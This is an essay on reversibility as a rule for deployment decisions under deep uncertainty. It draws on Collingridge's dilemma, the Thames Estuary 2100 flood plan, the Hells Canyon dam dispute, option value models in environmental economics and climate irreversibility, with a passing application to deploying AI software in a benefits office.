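# Reversibility as a Criterion for Deployment Decisions under Deep Uncertainty

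## Reversibility, deep uncertainty and the rule under test

A choice is reversible to the extent that someone can later undo its effects without giving up much compared with what is at stake. When people cannot foresee what a technology will do and disagree about how much its effects matter, they often follow a simple rule of preferring the more reversible choice. Versions of this rule appear in disputes over dams, nuclear waste, genetically modified crops, surveillance laws and the release of artificial intelligence (AI) models.

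A public office that pays welfare benefits might have to decide whether to let a machine-learning system rule on applications that caseworkers now handle. Supporters expect faster decisions at lower cost. Critics worry about bias, privacy and refusals that nobody can explain. Nordström (2021) argues in *AI under great uncertainty* that people making such decisions lack the information they need for a well-founded choice. A system may pick up patterns that its designers never intended, and no one can test it in every setting where it will run. She also warns that delay in making policy can itself seriously harm society.

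A preference for reversible choices can appeal to both supporters and critics of a deployment. Supporters can start without first winning the argument about consequences, and critics can have the deployment reversed if their fears come true. The two sides need to agree only on how to reverse it. But some of this appeal probably rests on vagueness about what reversal means. A supporter may picture an engineer switching the software off, while a critic pictures the office finding and compensating every applicant whom the system wrongly refused.

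### Risk and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between risk and uncertainty in 1921. A decision-maker faces risk when the probabilities of the possible outcomes are known, and uncertainty when they are unknown or do not exist. A fire insurer with ten thousand policies faces risk, because it can estimate fairly well how many houses will burn, though not which ones.

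Under deep uncertainty, as *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* explains for water planners, the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the model of how the system works, the probabilities, or the value of the outcomes. The model covers questions such as whether people who receive a mistaken refusal will appeal or give up. The probabilities include how often the software will err on unusual cases. Even two people with identical forecasts can disagree about the value of the outcomes, such as whether quicker payment for most applicants is acceptable if it means wrongful refusals for a few.

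It matters a good deal which part is in dispute, because keeping a choice open has *option value* (the extra worth of being able to choose later) only if someone will learn something in the meantime. Nordström draws on a classification by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. More information may settle factual uncertainty, but it does little for uncertainty about one's own values or about what is possible. She concludes that we cannot expect time or new information to resolve the uncertainty around AI policy. If that were true of every part of the problem, the case for reversibility would be much weaker, since there would be no reason to keep a second decision open if it would be made in the same ignorance as the first. But her conclusion seems too strong for the factual part. A benefits office that runs the software alongside its caseworkers on a thousand applications will learn how often the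 two disagree, even if people still disagree about what is fair.

### Degrees and kinds of reversibility

Few choices are wholly reversible or wholly permanent. Three measures help to place them on the scale between.

The *cost of reversal* covers everything lost by undoing a choice, including harm to people who have come to rely on it. It usually grows with time and use. The time reversal takes also matters, because harm can continue to accumulate during the repair. So does who has the power to reverse the choice. If only the software's supplier can restore the old system, the public has less control over reversal than it may think. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, made a related distinction. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) explains that he separated the ease of correcting a particular error from "controllability", which concerns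 how effectively, cheaply and promptly the wider society can redirect a technology.

Technical reversal is also easy to confuse with reversal of effects. Technical reversal means stopping the software or restoring the old version, while reversal of effects means that people and institutions return to where they were. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, mentions a computer program from 1989 that eventually replaced graduate teaching assistants in evaluating students' work. A university could delete such a program in an afternoon, but it would then need to find and train new markers, and the marks the program had already given would stay on students' records.

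A choice can be reversible for one party and permanent for another. The benefits office can return to using caseworkers if it pays for them, but an applicant who lost a home after a wrongful refusal may never get it back, even if the office apologises and pays the arrears. Anyone who claims that a deployment is reversible therefore needs to specify for whom.

### Collingridge's dilemma and his advice

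In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), Collingridge explained that a technology tends to be easy to change early on, when nobody knows enough about its social effects to justify changing it. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow". For example, a government in 1908 could have changed the design and use of cars with little trouble, but it had no means of anticipating air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see those harms, but change had become very hard. Collingridge attributed this difficulty to entrenchment, in which other technologies adjust to the new one until changing it means changing them too.

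Collingridge thought that better forecasting would not solve the problem. He held that people who decide about young technologies do so under ignorance, without the probabilities needed to calculate expected benefit, and should therefore choose options that are easy to correct. By his definition, a decision is easy to correct when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake does little damage and they can repair that damage quickly and at little expense. The definition requires detection as well as repair, so an office that can switch its software off within minutes but has no way of finding out which refusals were wrong does not meet it.

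He regarded three pieces of advice as equivalent: make decisions that are easy to correct, choose systems that are easy to control, and keep future options open. Genus and Stirling describe the signs he looked for. Long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure make a technology inflexible, and he found these traits in nuclear power, the US space shuttle and large irrigation schemes. Many small units are more flexible than a few large ones, but they lose some economies of scale. When nobody knows in advance what a remedy would cost, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because abandoning them wastes less money.

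Collingridge acknowledged that flexibility is generally expensive, and Croy builds his main objection on this point. To decide how much flexibility to buy, a developer must estimate the cost of monitoring, the cost of errors and the time that correction will take. But no one can estimate these things in the early days of a technology, when flexibility is supposed to matter most. A government that could not foresee air pollution in 1908 could hardly have estimated the cost of monitoring it. Croy adds that money spent on flexibility is wasted if future mistakes turn out to be trivial or rare, and that urgent goals such as a cure for AIDS can justify a less flexible approach. He also doubts that "keep your options open" means much as it stands. Every decision closes some options and opens others, so what counts is the number of *desirable* options, and identifying them requires some ability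 to predict.

Collingridge had a partial answer, which was that one can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without knowing how it will interact with the world around it. This seems right for ranking options. No one needs a forecast of error rates to see that a benefits office that keeps its caseworkers can reverse course more easily than one that dismisses them. But a ranking does not establish how many salaries the office should pay to keep that ability, and on this point Croy's objection stands. Croy also points out that ignorance is rarely total. The effects of the electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. His own recommendation is more modest than Collingridge's. Where knowledge is scarce, he would pursue varied alternatives and make sure that some of them are easy to correct.

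A later work, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, treats the two halves of the dilemma, knowledge and control, as separate conditions, either of which can fail without the other. It identifies several kinds of risk that have proved especially hard to manage, including risks that depend heavily on how people and governments respond to an innovation and risks from broad, loosely defined capabilities. General-purpose AI models appear to fit both descriptions.

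### Four tools and three versions of the rule

Decision-makers have four main tools for keeping a way back.

- Waiting postpones the commitment until more information arrives.
- Staged release gives a system to a few users, or in a limited form, and widens access as evidence comes in.
- A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it.
- Keeping what is withdrawn preserves the means of bringing it back, as when an AI developer stores the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of a model it has retired.

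A pause and a staged release produce different information. Some facts become known with time whether or not anyone uses the technology, so a pause is enough to learn them. Others, including most of what Collingridge's motorists eventually discovered, can be learned only through use, and a staged release will reveal more of these than a pause.

The rule comes in three versions, which differ in how much weight reversibility should carry. Suppose that a reversible choice has expected net benefit *R* and an irreversible one has expected net benefit *I*, both calculated as though nobody would learn anything more. Let *q* be the option value of the reversible choice.

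| Version | Take the reversible choice when |
|---|---|
| Tie-breaking | *R* and *I* are equal, or too close to separate |
| Priced | *R* + *q* is greater than *I* |
| Veto | always, however large *I* may be |

The tie-breaking version requires only a ranking of the choices by how easily someone could undo them. If one choice nearly always looks clearly better than the other, a rule for ties will seldom change a decision. But wide disagreement about *R* and *I* could make near-ties common, and then even this weak version would affect many decisions.

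The priced version treats reversibility like any other benefit, so a large enough gain can outweigh it. Cases in which someone estimated *q*, the estimate changed the decision and the expected information then arrived would support this version. It would be weakened if estimates of *q* proved so loose that each side could get the answer it wanted, or if reversal regularly cost far more than planners had assumed. A deeper difficulty is that all three quantities depend on probabilities and values, which the parties to a deeply uncertain decision dispute. Some theorists therefore turn to rules that work without probabilities, such as maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and minimax regret, which minimizes how far a choice can fall short of the best one in hindsight.

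The veto version is most plausible where the possible loss is both permanent and too large for any benefit to outweigh. It also assumes that a reversible alternative exists. Refusing a technology can have permanent effects too, as when people die of a condition it would have prevented. A veto on irreversible choices then rules out refusal as well, leaving no permissible option. Collingridge's own position is unclear. His remarks about the expense of flexibility suggest that he would weigh reversibility against other considerations, but Genus and Stirling also report his view that society ought to avoid decisions it cannot take in small steps, which comes close to a veto.

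### An option bought on purpose: the Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London's flood defences are an example of a public body paying to keep a choice open. The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river at Woolwich, has held back storm tides since the early 1980s. Together with some 330 kilometres of walls and embankments, it protects about 1.4 million people. Planners have to decide what should replace or reinforce the barrier as the sea rises, without knowing how fast it will rise.

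The Environment Agency, which is responsible for flood defence in England, compared two approaches in its *Thames Estuary 2100 Plan* (2014). It could make a single major investment at the start, large enough to last until the end of the century, or take several smaller steps and decide on the later ones as events unfolded. It rejected the single investment as costly, environmentally damaging and at risk of becoming a "white elephant" if flood risk grew more slowly than predicted.

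The agency monitors ten indicators, or "triggers for change", to decide when to take each step. They include mean sea level, the height of storm surges, the condition of the walls and public attitudes to flooding. Another is the number of times the barrier closes each year. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the first decade of monitoring, gives the limit as an average of 50 closures a year, because more frequent use leaves engineers too little time for maintenance. Planners project when an indicator will reach its limit, then subtract the years needed for design and construction to find the date by which they must decide. If the projections change, only the dates move, and the required heights of the walls stay the same.

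The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* reports that the first full review brought forward the deadline for raising the walls upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050, and the decision on the barrier's future from 2050 to 2040.

Keeping the choice open takes money and land. The Environment Agency has seven options for the end of the century and, according to its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, will need rights to land for all of them until it picks one. It has mapped two areas for a possible new barrier, of 4 square kilometres at Long Reach and 7 at Gravesend Reach. Demand for land in the estuary is very high, so this also burdens people who would like to build there. The plan also recommends foundations strong enough to carry higher defences later. These cost more at first, but the agency expects they can save money over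 the life of the structure.

The circumstances suited this approach unusually well. The original plan called for the same work until 2070 whether the agency later upgraded the old barrier or built a new one, so putting off the decision had little downside. The agency now also finds the balance of costs and benefits very similar for four of the seven options. With the options this close to a tie, the tie-breaking version of the rule would be enough to justify leaving the choice open. Only the priced version supports the further steps of reserving land and paying for stronger foundations.

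An option can still expire before its holder uses it. In e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*, the hydrologist Hannah Cloke criticises the "wait-and-see attitude" to the barrier and notes that the existing one took 31 years to arrive after the 1953 flood. The agency replies that it will reappraise the options before a review in 2030, and that deciding by 2040 leaves enough time to have a barrier working by 2070. More recent news supports Cloke's criticism. The Greenwich Wire (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in August that officials had told ministers the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060 because its gates are closing more often than anticipated. A new barrier could take as long as 30 years to build and cost at least £20 billion. If it takes 30 years, the agency would have to choose by 2030 to have a replacement ready by 2060, and would have had to choose by 2020 to have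 one ready by 2050.

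## The Hells Canyon dam and the value of keeping an option open

The priced version of the rule needs a figure for option value, which economists worked out how to calculate in 1974. One of them, Anthony Fisher, had just helped study a proposal to dam part of Hells Canyon, the deepest gorge in North America, where the Snake River runs between Idaho and Oregon. He and his colleagues concluded that the canyon was worth more without the dam, but they didn't use option value to reach that answer.

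### The dispute over High Mountain Sheep

Banzhaf (2016) recounts in *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics* that the early fight over the canyon was about who should dam it. Army engineers wanted one huge federal dam, while the Idaho Power company wanted three smaller ones and won. In 1957, four private utilities proposed another dam downstream, at High Mountain Sheep. TIME's *Power* gave its planned height as 670 feet (about 200 metres) and its cost as $257 million. A consortium of public utilities applied to build a rival dam nearby.

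The Federal Power Commission, which licensed such projects, asked the Department of the Interior for its opinion. *Interior Recommends Against Immediate Power License on Middle Snake* (1960) summarises the department's reply. It advised waiting, because a treaty with Canada would soon bring the region other hydropower and biologists could use the time to look for ways to get salmon and steelhead trout past high dams. This was an early argument for waiting to learn, and it covered both what could be learned and how little would be lost by delay. By 1962, however, the department wanted to build the dam itself. The Commission gave the licence to the private group in February 1964, by three votes to two according to TIME, while admitting that "real damage may and probably will be done" to the fish runs.

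The U.S. Supreme Court then reopened the question in *Udall v. Federal Power Commission* (1967). Justice William O. Douglas observed that the Commission had assumed the dam must be built, and built now, though neither the Commission nor its examiner had found that delay would be against the public interest. The Court sent the case back and told the Commission to consider whether to allow any dam there at all.

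### What the dam's accounts left out

John Krutilla, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, had already assessed dams on the Snake. In a 1958 book with Otto Eckstein, he treated the appeal of wilderness as outside economics. When he testified before the Commission as an expert in 1969, he counted the loss of the canyon as one of the dam's costs.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis measured the benefit of a hydroelectric dam as the saving over the cheapest alternative source of power, and assumed that this saving would last as long as the dam. Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972), in *Evaluating Benefits of Environmental Resources with Special Application to the Hells Canyon*, pointed out that the cost of generating power from fuel had fallen by about 4.5 percent a year for two decades, so a new dam would have to compete with steadily improving power stations. Allowing for this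 took only 5 to 10 percent off the dam's gross benefits but halved its net value, because the dam was only slightly cheaper than its competitors.

Each year's use of the untouched canyon, by contrast, would become more valuable as the population grew, incomes rose and more people took up outdoor recreation, because nobody can make a second Hells Canyon. Krutilla and his colleagues could not put a price on everything the canyon offered, so they asked how large its benefits would have to be in the first year for preservation to be worth as much as the dam.

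Their central case used a discount rate of 9 percent. They assumed that visits would grow by 10 percent a year at first, and more slowly once the canyon filled up with visitors, and that the value of a visit would rise by 5 percent a year. On these assumptions, each dollar of first-year benefit was worth $172.35 in present value over the life of the canyon. Dividing the dam's net present value of $13.8 million by this figure gives $80,122, the first-year benefit that preservation would need to match the dam.

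Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972), in *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, estimated the actual first-year benefit at $895,000, about eleven times the required amount. Nearly half came from 84,000 visitor days of fishing and other riverside use, valued at $5 each, and the rest came from hunting. The required amount never exceeded $147,422 under any combination of assumptions they tabulated. An analyst who followed the usual practice of comparing the $895,000 with the dam's average annual benefit of $2.9 million would have approved the dam.

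Without any growth, $895,000 a year at a 9 percent discount rate is worth about $10 million, which is less than the dam. But steady growth of roughly 2.5 percent a year would make up the difference, so the conclusion holds under much slower growth than the economists assumed. The values per visit are less well supported, because nobody had done proper demand studies and the team inferred them from what people paid for private fishing and hunting rights.

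None of this involved learning. Fisher and his co-authors treated the projected trends as known, with the dam losing value and the canyon gaining it, and concluded that the project should go ahead "immediately, if at all". Krutilla and Cicchetti listed option value among their omissions and noted that preservation was justified without it. The study is therefore good evidence for counting a permanent loss in full, but it only indirectly supports paying extra to keep a choice open.

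Congress took the decision away from the Commission. The U.S. Senate's *Middle Snake River moratorium* (1970) records a hearing on a bill to ban new dam licences on this stretch for ten years. Five years later, the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 94-199* (1975) went further and barred the Commission from licensing any new dam within the Hells Canyon National Recreation Area, which covers about 662,000 acres according to the White House's *Notice to the Press* (1976). It is hard to say how much the economists contributed, because conservationists had been fighting the dam in court and in Congress since 1967, according to 1859 Oregon's Magazine's *A fifty-year anniversary by the unlikely victors who saved Hells Canyon*.

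The delay let Congress decide with more knowledge than the Commission had in 1964. Oil prices had roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, and Fisher and colleagues had named a reversal of the long fall in energy costs as a reason to reconsider the dam, but Congress still chose to protect the canyon. Opinions about the value of a wild river, including Krutilla's, had also changed, which is some evidence against Nordström's doubt that time can do much to reduce uncertainty about values. The choice also remains fairly reversible because a later Congress could repeal the law, whereas no Congress could have restored the gorge once it was flooded.

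### The two-period model

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis has another flaw, which appears only when the future is uncertain. Analysts often replace each uncertain benefit with its average and then choose the option with the highest total. This assumes that people deciding later will know no more than people know today. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher corrected this flaw in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), as did Claude Henry in *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty* (1974). Michael Hanemann later restated their model in clearer notation, and *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) uses his version.

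A planner decides whether to develop a piece of wild land now (*d*₁ = 1) or leave it alone (*d*₁ = 0). If the planner leaves it alone, they can still develop it in the next period. Development in either period is permanent. The planner knows the first-period benefit, *B*₁. The second-period benefit, *B*₂, depends on a factor *θ* that is not yet known, such as how much people will come to value the wild land. *E* is the expected value, which is the average weighted by probability.

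Developing now is worth the same whether or not news arrives, because the planner can no longer act on it:

V(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

If the planner waits and learns nothing, the value is:

V∗(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

If the planner waits and discovers *θ* before choosing again, it is:

V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

The last two formulas differ only in the order of *E* and "max". A planner who learns nothing must pick whichever choice is better on average, while one who learns *θ* can pick the better choice in each case. Option value is the difference between the two, V̂(0) − V∗(0), and it can never be negative because a planner who learns *θ* can always ignore it.

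Ignoring interest, suppose development yields 6 in each period. Preservation yields nothing now, and later turns out to be worth either 20 or 0, with equal odds.

| Choice now | Total if preservation proves worth 20 | Total if it proves worth 0 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Wait, and learn nothing | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Wait, and learn the value | 20 | 6 | 13 |

A planner who learns nothing would keep the land wild in the second period, because an average of 10 is better than 6. A planner who learns the value of the wild land keeps it wild if it is worth 20 and develops it if it is worth 0, for an average of 13. The option value is therefore 13 − 10 = 3, which is enough to reverse the decision. In the notation of the priced rule, *R* is 10, *q* is 3 and *I* is 12.

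Suppose the yield of development rises from 6 to 8. Developing at once gives 16, while waiting to learn gives the average of 20 and 8, which is 14. The planner should therefore develop, although a veto on irreversible choices would forbid it. The option value rises from 3 to 4, because a planner who learns that the land is worthless if preserved can now develop it for 8 instead of 6. But waiting also gives up 8 in the first period, and the option value does not make up for that loss.

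Fisher and Hanemann applied the method to a remote part of the Mexican state of Jalisco, where a botanical search in the 1970s had found a wild relative of corn that grows back every year. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, guessed that a successful hybrid could save American farmers around $4 billion a year in seed and ground preparation. In their own calculation, Fisher and Hanemann gave preservation a one-in-four chance of bringing any benefit, up to $6.82 billion, and development a nine-in-ten chance, up to $7 billion. The expected future benefits were $3.11 billion for development and $0.76 billion for preservation. The option value was still $0.328 billion, so development would be worthwhile only if it beat preservation by more than that in the first period. The example shows that option value can be calculated, but Fisher and Hanemann chose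 the probabilities for illustration, and different ones would have given a different result.

### What the result depends on

The planner in the worked example should wait only because three conditions hold together. The first is that development is irreversible. If the planner could develop now and restore the land later at no cost, developing would yield 6 at once and then leave the same informed choice as waiting, for a total of 19, so there would be no reason to wait. Few real projects are either fully reversible or fully irreversible, and Fisher and colleagues accept that irreversibility need not be absolute. Land may return to the wild on its own, though often too slowly to help.

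The planner must also have a real prospect of learning something, since waiting without it gives only 10, and must be free to act on what they learn. If a contract or a law fixed the second decision in advance, the information would be worth nothing. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, describes these two conditions as depending on each other. Freedom to postpone has value because the planner will learn something, and the information has value because the planner can still change course.

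Fisher and Hanemann also assume that learning does not depend on development, and they call this assumption very important. They think it is reasonable for wild species, since researchers learn a plant's uses by studying it, not by clearing its habitat. It fits dams less well. The fish studies that Douglas cited found that only about 10 to 55 percent of young fish got out of a reservoir, and no one could have measured that without a reservoir to study. Planners who waited at High Mountain Sheep could learn something about fish partly because other people had already built dams elsewhere. Where no one has yet built anything similar, a planner who waits may learn very little.

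Fisher and Hanemann prove that the prospect of learning favours waiting, but their proof covers only a choice between full development and none. In other settings, including some models of carbon emissions, the prospect of learning can favour acting sooner.

### Insurance and investment

The planner in the example compares only expected values, and so treats a certain 10 as equal to an even chance of 20 or nothing. The gain comes entirely from being able to avoid the worse outcome once it is known, not from risk aversion.

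An older idea with the same name does involve attitudes to risk. A person who is not sure of ever visiting Hells Canyon might pay to guarantee that a visit stays possible, as people buy insurance. In the 1970s economists used "option value" for the amount by which such a payment exceeds the visit's expected benefit. As Fisher explains, this amount is essentially static, because it involves no later decision made with better information. It can also be negative, since money paid in advance is lost if the person never goes. Arrow and Fisher called their concept "quasi-option value" to distinguish it, but many environmental economists have since dropped the "quasi".

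A more closely related idea comes from the economics of business investment. In *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck consider a firm that can build a factory now or wait a year to see whether the price of its product rises or falls. The firm holds a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to take a costly practical step later. Dixit and Pindyck define the option's value as the difference between what the opportunity is worth if the firm can postpone its decision and what it is worth if the firm must decide now or never. Other work in this field uses the option's value to set the minimum expected return the firm needs before it commits.

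Fisher put the benefits of the dam problem into their equations and concluded that the investor's option value and the environmental option value are formally equivalent. In the worked example, however, the two differ. A planner who may postpone the decision can get 13, while one who must decide now or never can get 12 by developing at once, so the investor's option is worth 1. The environmental option value is 3. Fisher's result holds if waiting is the better choice even without learning, which is not the case in the example.

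Paul Mensink and Till Requate made this correction in a 2005 note on Fisher's paper. They split the investor's value into the environmental option value and a "pure postponement value", which is what waiting would gain or lose if nobody learned anything. In the example, the environmental option value is 3 and waiting without learning loses 2, so the investor's value is 3 − 2 = 1. A planner should therefore pay at most 1 for a study of the canyon, because the alternative is to develop immediately and receive 12. Someone who mistook the environmental option value for the price of information would be willing to pay up to 3.

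### When the parties share no probability

The main difficulty with using the formula under deep uncertainty is that it needs probabilities. In the first version of the example, if *p* is the chance that preservation proves worth 20, waiting and learning is worth 6 + 14*p*. This is more than 12 only if *p* is above about 43 percent.

Suppose that a power company puts *p* at 30 percent and a conservation group puts it at 70 percent. The company values waiting at 10.2 and wants to build, while the group values it at 15.8 and wants to wait. They would disagree about the dam even if they agreed on everything else in the model. The company calculates the larger option value, 4.2 against the group's 1.8, but still prefers to build. The group would preserve the land even if it had no prospect of learning more. Option value changes the decision only for someone who puts *p* between about 43 and 60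 percent.

Some economists have replaced the single probability with a range. In a common version, a form of maximin, the decision-maker calculates each choice's expected value at every probability in the range and judges the choice by the lowest one. With a range of 30 to 70 percent, waiting scores 10.2 and developing scores 12, so a planner using this rule develops. A planner confident that the chance was 50 percent would have waited, which means that doubt about the odds has led to the irreversible choice.

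The opposite can also happen. Suppose the canyon is certain to be worth 8 in the second period, while the dam yields 5 now and then either 20 or 0. At even odds, building now is worth 15 and waiting is worth 14. If the chance of the good result could be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent, building is worth 11 at worst and waiting is worth 11.6 at worst, so the cautious planner waits.

Kiyohiko Nishimura and Hiroyuki Ozaki studied a problem of this second kind in *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (2007), in which a firm is unsure of the odds governing its future profits. They found that a wider range of probabilities makes the firm more inclined to wait, as greater ordinary risk does. But greater risk raises the value of the investment opportunity, while a wider range lowers it. Jianjun Miao and Neng Wang found more generally, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise* (2011),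 that doubt about the odds can speed up a commitment or delay it, depending on whether it mostly affects the value of waiting or the value of what follows the commitment. People who cite deep uncertainty as a reason to prefer reversible choices tend to assume that the irreversible choice is more uncertain. That may often be true of new technologies, but it needs to be shown in each case.

Krutilla's approach to Hells Canyon can partly make up for the missing probabilities. He asked the parties to agree only on whether the canyon was worth more than a threshold, and the available estimate was several times higher than the highest threshold in his tables. The power company and the conservation group could likewise ask whether *p* is above 43 percent. If all their estimates fell on one side of that figure, they could settle the matter without agreeing on an exact probability. Because their estimates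 are 30 and 70 percent, they would need to look for evidence about *p* or find some other basis for the decision.

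## Carbon dioxide and irreversibility on both sides

A dam at Hells Canyon would have permanently flooded the gorge and used up a large sum of money that nobody could have recovered. Both losses were reasons to wait. With carbon dioxide, the two kinds of irreversibility favour opposite choices, because protecting the climate also takes investment, as Ha-Duong pointed out in *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices* (1998). A large part of every tonne emitted stays in the air for centuries, which is a reason to cut emissions before anyone knows how much harm they will do. But an electricity company that closes a coal plant early cannot get its money back if warming turns out to be mild, which is a reason to wait and learn more. A rule that favours the more reversible choice therefore cannot be applied until someone has worked out which choice that is.

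### When the prospect of learning lowers commitment

In the two-period model of the dam, the planner develops everything or nothing, and the prospect of learning can only favour waiting. But emissions can vary by degree, and Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, worked out a condition for choices of this kind. He compared two planners who hold the same beliefs today, one of whom will receive better information before the second decision. Better information, in his sense, leaves every possible user at least as well off. It also spreads later beliefs further apart, so the planner more often ends up confident that the harm will be severe or that it will be mild.

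In one of Epstein's examples, a planner can pave farmland for roads but can never turn the roads back into farms. Suppose that in the next period an extra hectare of road is equally likely to be worth 4 more or 4 less than a hectare of farm. For a planner who won't learn which, the two possibilities cancel out. If the planner will learn which, paving early gains nothing when the road is worth more, because they could pave then anyway, and loses 4 when it is worth less. Paving early therefore has an expected later loss of 2, so this planner paves less.

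In symbols, let *x* be the amount committed in the first period and *y* the second decision, which the planner must pick from the set *C(x)* that *x* has left open. Let π be the probabilities the planner will assign to the possible states of the world, *z*ᵢ, after hearing the news, and *U* the total benefit. The best the planner can then expect is:

J(x, π) = max over y in C(x) of Σ πᵢ U(x, y, zᵢ)

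Better information never raises the best *x* if ∂J/∂x is concave in π, and never lowers it if ∂J/∂x is convex. This is because better information spreads out π, and a concave function has a lower average when its inputs spread out, while a convex function has a higher one. In the road example, the later effect of an extra hectare is the smaller of zero and its expected net gain, and this minimum is concave in π. If ∂J/∂x is neither concave nor convex, better information can raise or lower the best *x*, depending on the odds and the kind of information.

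Irreversibility matters here only if it would stop the planner from doing something they want to do. Suppose the planner could learn only that the loss is 2 or that it is 6. They would regret the road either way, and the expected loss would be 4 with or without the news. Epstein shows that information changes the first decision only if the planner would want to undo it after some news but not after other news.

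He also found a case in which the intuition fails. In Epstein's model, people who will soon learn more about investment returns may save less now, even though spending is irreversible and saving keeps their options open. Better information will let them invest more wisely, so they expect to be richer later and have less need to save. The outcome depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how strongly people dislike gambles over a given share of their wealth. The prospect of learning raises saving if this measure is below 1 and lowers it if it is above 1.

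Narain, Hanemann and Fisher later argued in *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* that the preference for flexibility holds more widely than economists had thought. It holds if information is worth more to a planner who has kept more flexibility, but fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods.

### Why it matters whether anyone would want the carbon back

Carbon dioxide complicates the theory because today's emissions both narrow later choices and cause harm directly by adding to the stock in the air. Ulph and Ulph (1997) showed in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* that even the simplest model of warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions, so we cannot use his theorem to determine whether learning favours earlier cuts.

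An example shows how the answer can go either way. Suppose society emits 10 units now and *e* units later, and the later emissions bring a benefit of 10*e* − *e*²/2. A negative *e* means removing carbon, and the same formula gives the cost. Damage is θ(10 + *e*)²/2, where θ has an 80 percent chance of being 0.25 and a 20 percent chance of being 4, so its average is 1. The last unit emitted today adds θ(10 + *e*) to the damage.

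| Situation | Later emissions if damage is mild | Later emissions if damage is severe | Expected harm from the last unit emitted today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society learns nothing | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Society learns θ and can remove carbon | 6 | −6 | 6.4 |
| Society learns θ but cannot remove carbon | 6 | 0 | 11.2 |

If society can remove carbon, it will shrink the stock when the stock is most harmful. Today's emissions then do less damage on average, so the prospect of learning how harmful carbon is gives society a reason to emit *more* now. If removal is impossible, society is stuck with all 10 units even if it learns that they are very harmful, so the prospect of learning is a reason to emit less.

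If the severe value of θ were 1 instead of 4, bad news would lead society to stop emitting, but not to want to remove carbon it had already emitted. The ban on removal would then make no difference, and learning would again favour higher emissions today. So the permanence of carbon gives a reason for early cuts, beyond the lasting damage itself, only if there is a real chance that people will later want emissions below zero.

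### Attitudes to risk

The 1992 Rio Declaration holds that where damage may be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective prevention. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, asked when the expectation of better science would justify *more* prevention today. In their model, people consume a good that may prove toxic. Welfare in the second period is *v*(*c*₂ − *x*(δ*c*₁ + *c*₂)), where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are consumption in the two periods, δ is the share of first-period consumption that remains harmful, and *x* is the unknown harm per unit.

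Even if people can fully reverse the build-up, learning has two opposing effects on current consumption. Better decisions later make people better off on average, so they worry less and consume more now. But future consumption will also depend more on what scientists discover, and people who dislike that added risk will consume less now to protect themselves, which economists call prudence.

Gollier and colleagues found that caution is justified only if prudence is at least twice risk aversion. Absolute risk aversion is *A* = −*v*″/*v*′ and absolute prudence is *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″, so the condition is *P* ≥ 2*A*. With constant relative risk aversion γ, *A* is γ/*c* and *P* is (γ + 1)/*c*, and the condition reduces to γ ≤ 1. Published estimates of γ run from 0.1 to 100, so they do not show whether the condition holds. Even when it holds, the condition guarantees caution only for one family of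 utility functions, for small risks, or for risks with two possible outcomes.

In their numerical example, γ is 0.5 and science can shift even odds to 70–30 one way or the other. The prospect of learning this cuts first-period consumption from 10 to 4, or to less than 2 if people cannot draw down the toxic stock. With γ at 1, the prospect of learning affects consumption only when that constraint binds. With γ at 2, it raises consumption if there is no constraint, but can raise or lower it if there is one.

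Many climate models of the 1990s assumed a γ of 1, which Gollier and colleagues suggest may explain why the modelers found that learning made little difference. The models also left out any binding limit on removal. Gollier and colleagues thought it "rather unlikely" that anyone would want to emit a negative volume of gas.

### Which irreversibility won in the climate models

Charles Kolstad's *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (1996) considers both irreversibilities together, describing a choice between emitting too little, to avoid lasting environmental harm, and investing too little in pollution control, to avoid wasting capital. In an earlier three-period model of his, faster learning lowered first-period emissions if the cost of control was recoverable, but had an ambiguous effect if part of that cost was sunk.

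In *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996), Kolstad then used a model of economic growth with uncertain climate damage and found no significant effect from the build-up of greenhouse gases. In his related work with DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy, sunk capital had the stronger effect, although he made an exception for catastrophes. This is probably because good news about the climate leaves society with control equipment it no longer wants, while bad news in these models rarely makes anyone want negative emissions. Kolstad also found that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it preserves flexibility. Governments can therefore make early action more reversible, which weakens the case for waiting.

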